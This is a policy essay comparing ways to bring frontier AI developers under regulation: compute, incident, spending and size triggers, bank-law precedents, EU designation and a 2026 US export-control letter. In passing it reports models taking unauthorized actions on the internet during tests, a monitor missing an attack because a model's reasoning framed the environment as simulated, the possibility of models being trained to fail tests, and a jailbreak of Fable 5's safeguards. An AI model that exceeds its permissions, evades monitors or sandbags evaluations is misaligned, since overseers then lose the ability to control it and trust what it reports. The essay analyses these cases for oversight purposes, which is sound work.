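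Such a trigger would also be easier to apply than California's deception type, because the developer wouldn't have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. It also wouldn't depend on the cause, which can take months to establish. On July 30 Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, but by September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. An early report would have had the facts right, and only its explanation would have needed correcting. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers amend a report.

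Even a broad duty only works if somebody notices the incident. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and came to light in August. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so it never starts for a company that doesn't check its records. New York's "reasonable belief" test has the same problem, because a company that hasn't looked has no facts on which to base a belief. A law could require developers to monitor their tests, but monitors also miss incidents. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

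The incidents are also evidence against relying on tests alone. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no solution within its limits and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It has since added one, but this will help only if the next incident is similar.

### How tests and incidents handle cases A and B

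A capability trigger suits case A, in which a known company trains its leading model with less compute than the threshold, because such a company has the staff and equipment to run the tests. The EU can use such a trigger for a model below 10^25 FLOP, but somebody has to establish that the model's capabilities are high enough. In the three American states, developers have to set capability thresholds only for models above 10^26 operations. The capability test therefore can't correct the compute threshold's misses, because developers don't have to run it on models below that threshold.

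SB 53's whistleblower rules do cover such a model. They protect safety staff at a frontier developer who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and for these rules the statute defines that risk by reference to any foundation model, with no minimum compute. If the company in case A has trained a frontier model before, an employee could warn the attorney general about the newer one, but whether the state hears about the danger would then depend on one person's willingness to speak.

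Case B, a capable model from an unknown company, is much harder, because a small company may lack the expertise to run a biological or cyber test even if it knows the law requires one. But once the model is public, outsiders can test it without the company's training records. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, already runs its own hacking tests. In August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of these tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Such a body could find a dangerous model that no compute estimate would have flagged, but it would first have to pick that model out of the many that companies release.

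An incident might bring the unknown company to the regulator's attention. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, although the state has to review only the reports from developers. But victims are an unreliable source. Hugging Face noticed its attacker but didn't know who had built it, and the first two organisations that Anthropic reached about its incidents hadn't noticed anything. SB 53 also requires the company itself to report a critical incident if it trained its model with more than 10^26 operations. However, the penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a company with less than $500 million in revenue would face no penalty under the statute for failing to report.

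## Triggers based on the size and spending of the developer

SB 53's trigger combines a $500 million revenue threshold for the company with criteria for the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should mainly target the company. Their proposal for "entity-based regulation", which the Carnegie Endowment published in July 2025, would apply frontier AI rules to developers based on how much they spend on AI research, regardless of which models they build.

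### Why regulate the company

Proponents of triggers based on a developer's size and spending start from the problems of counting training compute, but they don't think a better measure of the model would solve them. A trigger based on a dangerous property or ability, such as a persistent tendency to deceive people, would give developers a reason not to test for it, because finding it would bring them under the law. Developers could avoid the law by skipping those tests, and the public currently gets most of its information about these abilities from them.

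Ball and Ramakrishnan also considered regulating how people use AI. Such rules would place duties on customers, who usually can't detect that a model has learned to deceive and may be deceived themselves. Rules on use can also apply very broadly. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses whose AI systems materially affected access to jobs, loans or insurance. A firm that advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

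Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks and drug companies. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's safe product can suddenly become risky if the bank's internal processes fail, so regulators watch the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product, because its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the developer. This is convincing for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. An open-weight model is more like the drug, since the developer can't recall or repair the copies people have downloaded.

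### The sample trigger

The paper's sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The research that counts is work to train AI models on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim that the models perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better.

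The figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computation, or combine spending with a compute threshold. Including planned spending matters more than the amount, because it lets duties begin before the company has trained anything. A start-up that raises $3 billion in January and budgets $1.5 billion for the year would be covered from the start. But budgets are easy to revise, and because they are private, a regulator would mostly learn of them from the company.

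Once a law covers a company because of its size or spending, it can address dangers that don't come from any one model. Suppose a developer guards a powerful new training method badly, and a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. The developer's models may all be harmless, so a duty to test them would not help. Regulators could list the methods that need protection, but the list might itself reveal valuable secrets. A duty to test models would also not help if a company fails to vet an employee who later sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolishes the internal committee that was supposed to prevent this.

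These triggers also cover models that a company uses only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the staff and the other software involved. They also imagine a company that has both a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Each might cause no concern on its own, and testing them separately could miss what they can do together.

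A spending trigger doesn't guarantee any of this, because the duties also have to concern the company's activities. A law that covered big spenders but only required them to test models above 10^26 operations would leave open the gap it was meant to close. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't specify the duties, and their examples range from regular disclosure to supervision as strict as that of nuclear plants.

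### Revenue, spending and the FRONTIER Act

High revenue shows that a company can afford lawyers and auditors, and usually that many people use its products, while high research spending shows that it is trying to build something advanced, possibly years before it has a product to sell. SB 53 uses annual gross revenue, including that of affiliates, according to the copy on the legal site Counsel Stack. A rich laboratory with no customers is therefore exempt from the stricter duties.

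The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 had the same gap. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post from the Canary Institute, calls it the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. According to the post, his later company, Safe Superintelligence, was worth $32 billion and had about 320 words on its website.

Seven weeks after that draft, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which added a spending test. The table lists the tiers in the July text, with duties taken from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Trahan's office. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

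| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports with risk assessments; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A published safety framework, a yearly independent audit, registration, and reports of catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
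| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The Canary Institute's post estimates that the top tier, very large developers, includes about five companies. Under the bill's emergency power, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Licensed assessors would have to refer such a risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers must have an assessor. For other developers, the Secretary would depend on incident reports and any other information that came to light.

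The bill requires both amounts to be calculated on the first day of each month, over the previous 36 months. This makes it hard to avoid a threshold by moving a payment from December to January. It also covers steady spenders that a yearly test would miss. A company that spends $900 million every year never crosses Ball and Ramakrishnan's yearly threshold, but it reaches the bill's $1 billion threshold early in its second year.

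The post credits the bill with fixing the loophole, which it does for the lowest tier. A laboratory without revenue would have to provide transparency and incident reports as soon as it crossed the compute threshold. But the large tier requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory could spend $5 billion, earn nothing, and still have no duty to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor or register. Changing "both" to "either" would cover that laboratory, but it would also bring in any frontier developer with modest sales and a small research budget. Dropping the revenue condition would be simpler.

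The three tests can give quite different results for the same company. All the companies in this table are invented.

| Company | SB 53's stricter tier | The July bill's large tier | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory: earns $5 billion and spends $6 billion a year, has passed 10^26 | Covered | Covered, and very large after two years | Covered |
| New laboratory: no revenue, spent $1.5 billion last year, has passed 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
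| Mid-sized laboratory: earns $100 million and spends $400 million a year, has passed 10^26 | Not covered | Covered in its third year | Not covered |
| Retail group: earns $20 billion a year, spent $300 million on a single model past 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Efficient laboratory: earns $5 billion and spends $6 billion a year, has never passed 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
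| Small company: spent $5 million distilling a capable model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Spending is also harder to count than revenue, which companies already report for tax and to investors. Under the bill, spending includes money for training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it. A company near the threshold could therefore cross it by hiring more safety testers, which the rule should not discourage. If a cloud company supplies chips in return for shares, someone has to value the exchange. If a data centre trains models at night and serves customers by day, its costs have to be divided between the two uses.

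### Changing the amounts

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need revision much less often than a compute threshold, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. They are probably right if the aim is to identify the leaders, who compete by spending as much as they can raise and so are likely to stay above a fixed amount. Their argument is less convincing for detecting a particular dangerous ability, because as compute efficiency improves, a company can reach last year's frontier for far less than the leaders paid, even if salaries and data don't get cheaper.

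The July bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithms and hardware, which are usually reasons to lower the thresholds. A review every two years could therefore find that a threshold was too high, but the official could not reduce it. The Canary Institute wants the compute threshold to be adjustable downward instead.

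LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July version of the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the revision, unlike the July version, would not override stronger state laws, and that Obernolte has not formally joined it. If the revision passed in that form, a company might have to work out its size separately under federal and California law.

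Ball has also drafted a statute that measures size by average monthly users in the United States over twelve months, with the trigger set at 25 million. Ball counts users of similar products and affiliated companies together. Like other measures of impact, user numbers don't help before a model is released, or when a laboratory keeps its best model for internal use and that model has no public users.

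### Affiliates and joint ventures

Any threshold based on size gives companies a reason to split up. A developer that plans to spend $1.8 billion could give two subsidiaries $900 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" when a separate company is a sham, and bank regulators treat companies under common control as one. Very few companies can claim to be at the frontier of AI, so a sudden split would be easy to notice.

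The definition of an affiliate needs careful drafting. SB 53 treats a company as an affiliate if it controls, is controlled by, or shares a controller with the developer, directly or indirectly. The July bill's definition mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it excludes a parent that owns a laboratory directly, the most common arrangement. A court would probably try to avoid that result, but the drafters could prevent the argument by adding the word "directly".

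Joint ventures are harder to address because there may be nothing improper about them. Suppose two large companies each own half of a laboratory, which trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and lets both parents use it for free. The laboratory spends $2 billion but has no revenue. If neither parent controls it alone, neither parent's revenue counts, and the laboratory stays in the bill's lowest tier. The bill doesn't define control. Under American bank law, a shareholder with at least 25% of any class of voting shares has control, so a similar rule for AI would count both parents' revenue. But it would also cover some investors who have a large stake and little say in how the laboratory works.

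### The $50 billion line in bank law

Bank regulators have used size triggers for years. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards covered capital, liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can sell quickly), stress tests and plans for an orderly closure. The act also let officials designate individual firms that were not banks for stricter standards.

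Many regional banks thought the threshold was too low. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), told the Senate in 2015 that banks like his did not pose systemic risks. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. It exempted banks below $100 billion immediately and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to keep for those in between. In 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories, and most of this middle group received the lightest rules.

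The change was much larger than inflation justified. Consumer prices had risen by about 15% since 2010, which would have raised the threshold to about $58 billion.

SVB had just reached the old threshold when Congress raised it. The bank's parent company had about $51 billion in assets at the end of 2017, $71 billion at the end of 2019 and $211 billion two years later, but it never reached the $250 billion at which the strict standards applied automatically. It put much of the added money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Two days later the government declared a systemic risk exception so that it could protect every depositor.

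### Whether the line or the supervisors failed

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that the relaxed rules and a less assertive style of supervision had made effective oversight harder. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have faced a full liquidity requirement, which the review estimated it would have missed by about 9% in December 2022 and 17% in February 2023. Under the new rules, the Federal Reserve would not have stress-tested SVB until 2024, three years after the bank passed $100 billion.

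Randal Quarles, who held Barr's post when the Federal Reserve relaxed the rules, denied that the change caused SVB's failure. Good evidence supports him. SVB's dependence on large uninsured deposits and its exposure to rising interest rates were basic banking problems, which examiners can act on at a bank of any size. Examiners had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses, and it had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. An earlier stress test might not have helped much, because the severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall. Congress's audit office concluded in April 2023 that regulators had identified problems but had not escalated them in time.

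Weak supervision seems the more direct cause of SVB's collapse, since the Federal Reserve already had the power to make the bank fix its problems. But the size categories also did damage by delaying stricter oversight. They were based on average assets over four quarters, which lagged behind the size of a bank growing this fast. The trigger worked as designed when SVB moved up a category in 2021, but the bank collapsed before the preparation it allowed was finished. A new team of supervisors took over after the move and issued its first ratings in August 2022, seven months before the collapse.

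An AI law could easily repeat this mistake, because AI companies can grow even faster than SVB did. The July bill does better by checking size monthly and giving a newly large developer 90 days to publish its framework, although no developer would have to publish one in the bill's first year. SVB also shows that even when a law covers a company and the regulator knows what is wrong with it, the regulator can still fail to act.

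### Staying just below the line

Banks near a size line have a reason to stop growing. Let K be the yearly cost of the extra duties, and m the yearly profit on each additional dollar of assets. A bank that would naturally grow to size S, above the line T, gains m × (S − T) by crossing and pays K. It does better to stay below when

S − T < K / m

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the duties apply to banks with at least $10 billion in assets and cost each bank $10 million a year (K), and that each extra dollar of assets earns one cent a year (m). Then K / m is $1 billion, so banks that would otherwise have grown to between $10 billion and $11 billion stop just short of $10 billion. This leaves a cluster of banks just below the threshold and a gap above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

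*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) estimates what Dodd-Frank's duties cost American banks from how the banks clustered below its $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds, compared with the smooth spread of sizes expected without them. The costs were substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. When companies predict what an AI law will cost them, their choices about whether to grow past its threshold are better evidence than their testimony.

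Bunching would mostly affect AI companies a step below the largest. Suppose the duties began at $1 billion of spending and cost $5 million a year, and each extra dollar of research earned ten cents in profit. Only companies that wanted to spend between $1 billion and $1.05 billion would hold back. A laboratory that planned to spend $6 billion would not cut its budget by five-sixths to avoid the duties. The range would widen if the duties cost more, which favors several tiers that each add a little work. The July bill's tiers are far apart, and each adds a lot of work at once.

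Bunching gets worse when inflation pushes ordinary firms toward a fixed threshold. In November 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, raised many of the thresholds in its own regulations and tied them to consumer prices. The threshold for a mandatory annual independent audit, for example, rose from $500 million in assets to $1 billion. Only Congress can index the $250 billion threshold, because it is in the Dodd-Frank Act. Indexing an AI spending threshold to consumer prices would be easy but would achieve little, since inflation of a few percent a year is tiny compared with the changes in what a dollar of research can produce.

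### Large companies and small ones

Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger works very well in case A, where a known company's leading model is below the compute threshold, because it covers any company that spends over $1 billion a year, whatever its FLOP count. The regulator could ask about the new model, the older ones and anything the company uses internally. SB 53 and the July bill lack this advantage because they apply their size tests only to developers that have already passed 10^26 operations. Even if an earlier model had brought the company under the July bill, the company's safety framework would have to cover only models above the threshold, as under SB 53.

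Triggers based on size work poorly in case B, where a capable model comes from a company the regulator has never heard of. A start-up that spends $5 million on distillation is far below any of these amounts. This exemption is partly deliberate. Representative Scott Franklin, who cosponsored the July bill, praised it for covering only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and sparing start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Exempting start-ups makes sense for a regulator with limited staff, as long as only large companies can build dangerous models.

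Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this may stop being true. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, they think rules for the largest developers would still be necessary but no longer enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the risks those rules would miss. Strict limits on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation, so they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

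Case B is more hopeful when the unknown developer is a company with a lot of money. A laboratory that quietly spends $2 billion has investors, landlords and chip suppliers who know it exists, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would apply to it before it released anything. But private companies don't have to publish their research budgets. Under the July bill, only developers in the large tier have to register, so a secretive laboratory without revenue would not appear on the public list even after it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

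## Decisions that name a particular company or model

Any trigger based on compute, tests or size will leave out some company that the law should cover. Designation lets an authority bring that company under the law by name. In a careful procedure, the authority gathers evidence, tells the company what it proposes and why, hears the reply, decides, and gives written reasons that a court can review. These steps protect companies from mistakes and favoritism, but they take time.

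### Non-bank firms after the 2008 crisis

In 2008 the US government committed up to $182 billion to rescue AIG, an insurance group that the Federal Reserve did not supervise. Two years later the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators that the Treasury secretary chairs. FSOC can put a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if it finds that the company's financial distress, or its size, activities or links with other firms, could threaten the country's financial stability. The act lists ten considerations, such as how much the company borrows, and lets FSOC consider any other risk-related factor it thinks appropriate, but doesn't specify how to weigh them.

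A company can ask for a hearing before the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) takes its final vote on designating it. At least two-thirds of the voting members have to agree, including the Treasury secretary. The company then has 30 days to sue, and the court reviews only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", which mostly depends on whether FSOC considered the relevant factors and explained its reasoning. FSOC has to reconsider every designation each year.

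Under its 2012 guidance, FSOC took a closer look at firms that had at least $50 billion in assets and at least one other warning sign, such as $20 billion of debt. Meeting these thresholds triggered only a review. FSOC eventually designated four firms.

| Firm | Designated | How the designation ended |
|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | FSOC rescinded it in September 2017 |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | FSOC rescinded it in June 2016, after the firm had more than halved its assets |
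| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | FSOC rescinded it in October 2018 |
| MetLife | December 2014 | A federal court annulled it in March 2016 |

GE Capital's exit is how the system should work, because the company removed most of the risk and FSOC then removed the duties.

### Why MetLife won

Judge Rosemary Collyer annulled MetLife's designation for three reasons. FSOC had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it assumed MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. It also never estimated the resulting losses well enough to show serious damage to the economy. And it refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife.

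These correspond to the three quantities in the earlier formula for misses and false alarms. FSOC had assumed the probability of danger (p), left the harm (M) vague and ignored the burden (F). The government appealed, arguing that the statute concerns what a company's distress could do, however unlikely that distress is. The argument is reasonable, since few people in 2006 would have called AIG likely to fail. But a new administration dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court decided the question.

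FSOC adopted much of the judge's reasoning in its December 2019 guidance. It promised to assess the likelihood of distress, to designate a firm only if the benefits exceeded the costs, and to first try addressing risky activities across a whole industry. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said in 2023 that a designation under this guidance could take six years. FSOC replaced the guidance that November and dropped all three commitments. The power to designate firms became much harder to use and then easier again, although Congress had not changed the statutory test.

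Even under the original guidance, FSOC took about 17 months to designate MetLife after telling the company it was under review. If compute efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls about thirteenfold in that time (6^(17/12) ≈ 12.7). A model could therefore become ordinary before a review this slow ended.

### Scoring the largest banks

Regulators designate the world's most important banks much more mechanically. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, uses 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories. Each indicator compares a bank with the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks:

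indicator score = 10,000 × (the bank's amount / the sample's total)

Here is the calculation for an invented bank, with the indicators in each category already combined.

| Category | Bank's share of the total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.0% | 200 |
| Links with other financial firms | 1.5% | 150 |
| Services that would be hard to replace | 3.0% | 300 |
| Complexity | 1.0% | 100 |
| Business across borders | 2.5% | 250 |
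| Average | | 200 |

A score of 130 or more makes a bank globally important. Scores from 130 up are divided into buckets 100 points wide, each with its own extra capital requirement. At 200, this bank is in the lowest bucket (130 to 229) and needs extra capital worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets. If its share of complexity rose from 1% to 3%, its score would be 240, and it would need 1.5%. Supervisors can use their judgement to add a bank that scores below 130, but the Committee expects them to do so only in exceptional cases.

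A bank can largely predict its own designation this way, and it has much less to argue about in court than MetLife did. The method still has weaknesses. In March 2024 the Committee proposed using averages over the year, because some banks were shrinking just before the year-end measurement. The scores are also relative, so if every bank doubled in size, no score would change.

AI regulators could build a similar score from benchmark results, user numbers and compute, but they would struggle to calculate the totals across all developers. Banks need licenses and file detailed accounts, so supervisors know every bank that might belong in the sample, but no AI regulator has such a list of developers.

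### Designation by the European Commission

Article 51(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. The criteria it applies are in Annex XIII and are closer to FSOC's unweighted list than to the bank score.

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must include its facts and reasons, and a point of contact for the provider. The alert imposes no duties by itself. The Commission can respond by requesting information from the provider, and can still decide not to designate the model.

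A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, and it can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The Commission also has to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, so other developers can see which models have qualified.

Suing may not delay a company's duties. Under a separate EU law on large digital platforms, the Commission designated TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in September 2023. ByteDance sued that November, but the court refused to suspend the designation and dismissed the case in July 2024. The Commission had based the designation mainly on numerical thresholds, which are easier to defend than a judgement about what a model can do.

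### A license requirement by letter

American export law lets officials act much faster. Exporters normally check a public list of controlled goods to find out whether they need a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* also lets the agency inform a single company that specific exports need a license, because of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will get them. The company need not have done anything wrong or known about the risk. The duty starts with the notice, and officials review any application with a presumption of denial.

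Lawyers call these notices "is-informed letters". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department, the Bureau's parent agency, regularly sends similar letters to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters are private and often precede a public rule. Nvidia, for example, received one about its A100 and H100 chips in August 2022, six weeks before the first general chip controls.

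### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The department first used such a letter against AI models in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

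On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the company needed a license before it could provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter.

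Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The company disabled both models for everyone that evening because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. The letter required a license for some users and did not order a shutdown, but hundreds of millions of users lost access.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
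| June 12 | The Commerce Department requires a license, and Anthropic disables both models |
| June 26 | A second letter exempts Mythos 5 for listed organizations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff |
| June 30 | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access |

Anthropic got the models back by negotiating, not by obtaining a license or winning in court. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. According to the second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". The final letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5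 export restrictions*, referred to the Bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. It is hard to tell from these documents whether the new filter, the promises or something else was decisive, so another company in the same position would not know what to offer.

### Whether the letter was justified

Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. In its tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the letter covered one company's product and left similar abilities available elsewhere. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

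Officials disagreed with Anthropic. One blamed the company's "recklessness" and its unwillingness to address the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress in July that the decision came from the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said none was required. Outsiders can check Anthropic's argument in some detail, but not the government's, because the government has not published its evaluation.

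The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), from a law firm, finds that the letter cited the military-intelligence rule and a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. Mayer Brown identifies three problems:

- The department had previously claimed control over model weights, but never over a model as such.
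- In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau had treated remote use of software as something other than an export, provided that no technology or source code changed hands. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress.
- The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person in the world.

The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for its concern. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's authority. Such a case is harder to win than MetLife's because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review of agency action. The judge may also have nothing left to decide now that the controls have been withdrawn, in which case the same legal questions will come up again with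 the next letter.

### Voluntary access before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that seemed gentler. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed officials to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that designation after consulting other officials.

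The order then called for a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, developers could ask whether a model under development is covered. They could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorize any mandatory license for new models. Coverage depends only on cyber abilities, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself make a model covered.

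The June letter made it riskier to decline. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration approved a wider release in early July, and argues that the voluntary framework and the threat of export controls together amount to licensing. Kessler's testimony supports this reading. Asked what would happen if the next laboratory did not come forward, he said that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

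The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete but would not say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that it was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. A developer could train a model to fail the test questions, which is a good reason to keep them secret. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, the deadlines or the way to appeal.

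### Speed and fairness

The three kinds of designation give companies very different protection.

| | FSOC | EU AI Act | Individual export notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Threat to financial stability | Capabilities or impact equal to those of leading models | Risk of diversion to military intelligence |
| Is the company heard first? | Yes, except in emergencies | Yes, under general EU law | No |
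| Reasons | Detailed and written | Written | The June letter cited laws but gave no evidence |
| Court review | Whether the decision was arbitrary | Full challenge in the EU's courts | Very limited |
| Time | About 17 months for MetLife | No deadline for a decision | Immediate |

All three can handle case A, the known company below the compute threshold. The June letter named two model families, so it applied to them regardless of how many operations Anthropic had used to train them. It also took effect within hours, which matters if a model really is helping attackers.

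The danger is that officials may use this power for other reasons. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic since early 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government had also put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security notes that this history led some people to suspect officials had singled Anthropic out. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Published reasons would have helped settle the matter. MetLife could hold FSOC to its own guidance, but Anthropic had nothing comparable to rely on because the Commerce Department had published no standard for dangerous models.

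Speed and a fair hearing are easier to combine than the June episode suggests. In an emergency, Dodd-Frank lets FSOC vote by a two-thirds majority to skip the usual notice and hearing. FSOC must then notify the company within 24 hours. If the company requests a hearing, FSOC must hold it within 15 days and make a final decision within 30 days after the hearing.

The formula for misses and false alarms supports this arrangement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model would do 1,000 times as much harm as a one-day suspension, and that suspending it would prevent that harm. A one-day suspension is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 0.1% (1/1,001). For an 18-day suspension, as long as the June controls lasted, the threshold is about 1.8% (18/1,018). Officials can reasonably act on weak evidence for a day or two, but they should need better evidence to continue.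 A law could make an emergency order expire after two weeks unless officials publish their reasons and give the company a hearing. The Center for American Progress proposes a similar temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

### Naming a company nobody knows

Designation is weakest in case B, because officials can't write to a company they don't know exists. The EU's scientific panel must include a contact for the provider in its alert. The AI Act requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, which is meant to ensure that such a contact exists. But it exempts providers of most free and open-source models unless the model poses systemic risk, so the provider of an obscure open-weight model may not have to appoint a representative until the model qualifies for the duties the representative is supposed to help enforce.

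How the government learned of Fable 5's weakness is also not very reassuring. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) traces the action to a warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that sells access to its models. A famous model attracts skilled researchers who look for flaws and know whom to tell, but a distilled model from a start-up with 200 customers may have nobody examining it.

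Voluntary access has a similar weakness. The benchmark is classified, so a small company can't work out whether its model is covered without asking the government, and it may not know enough to ask. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials briefed a handful of companies, and that people in the industry worried others might not take part because they knew too little about the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) adds that much of the industry didn't know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners.

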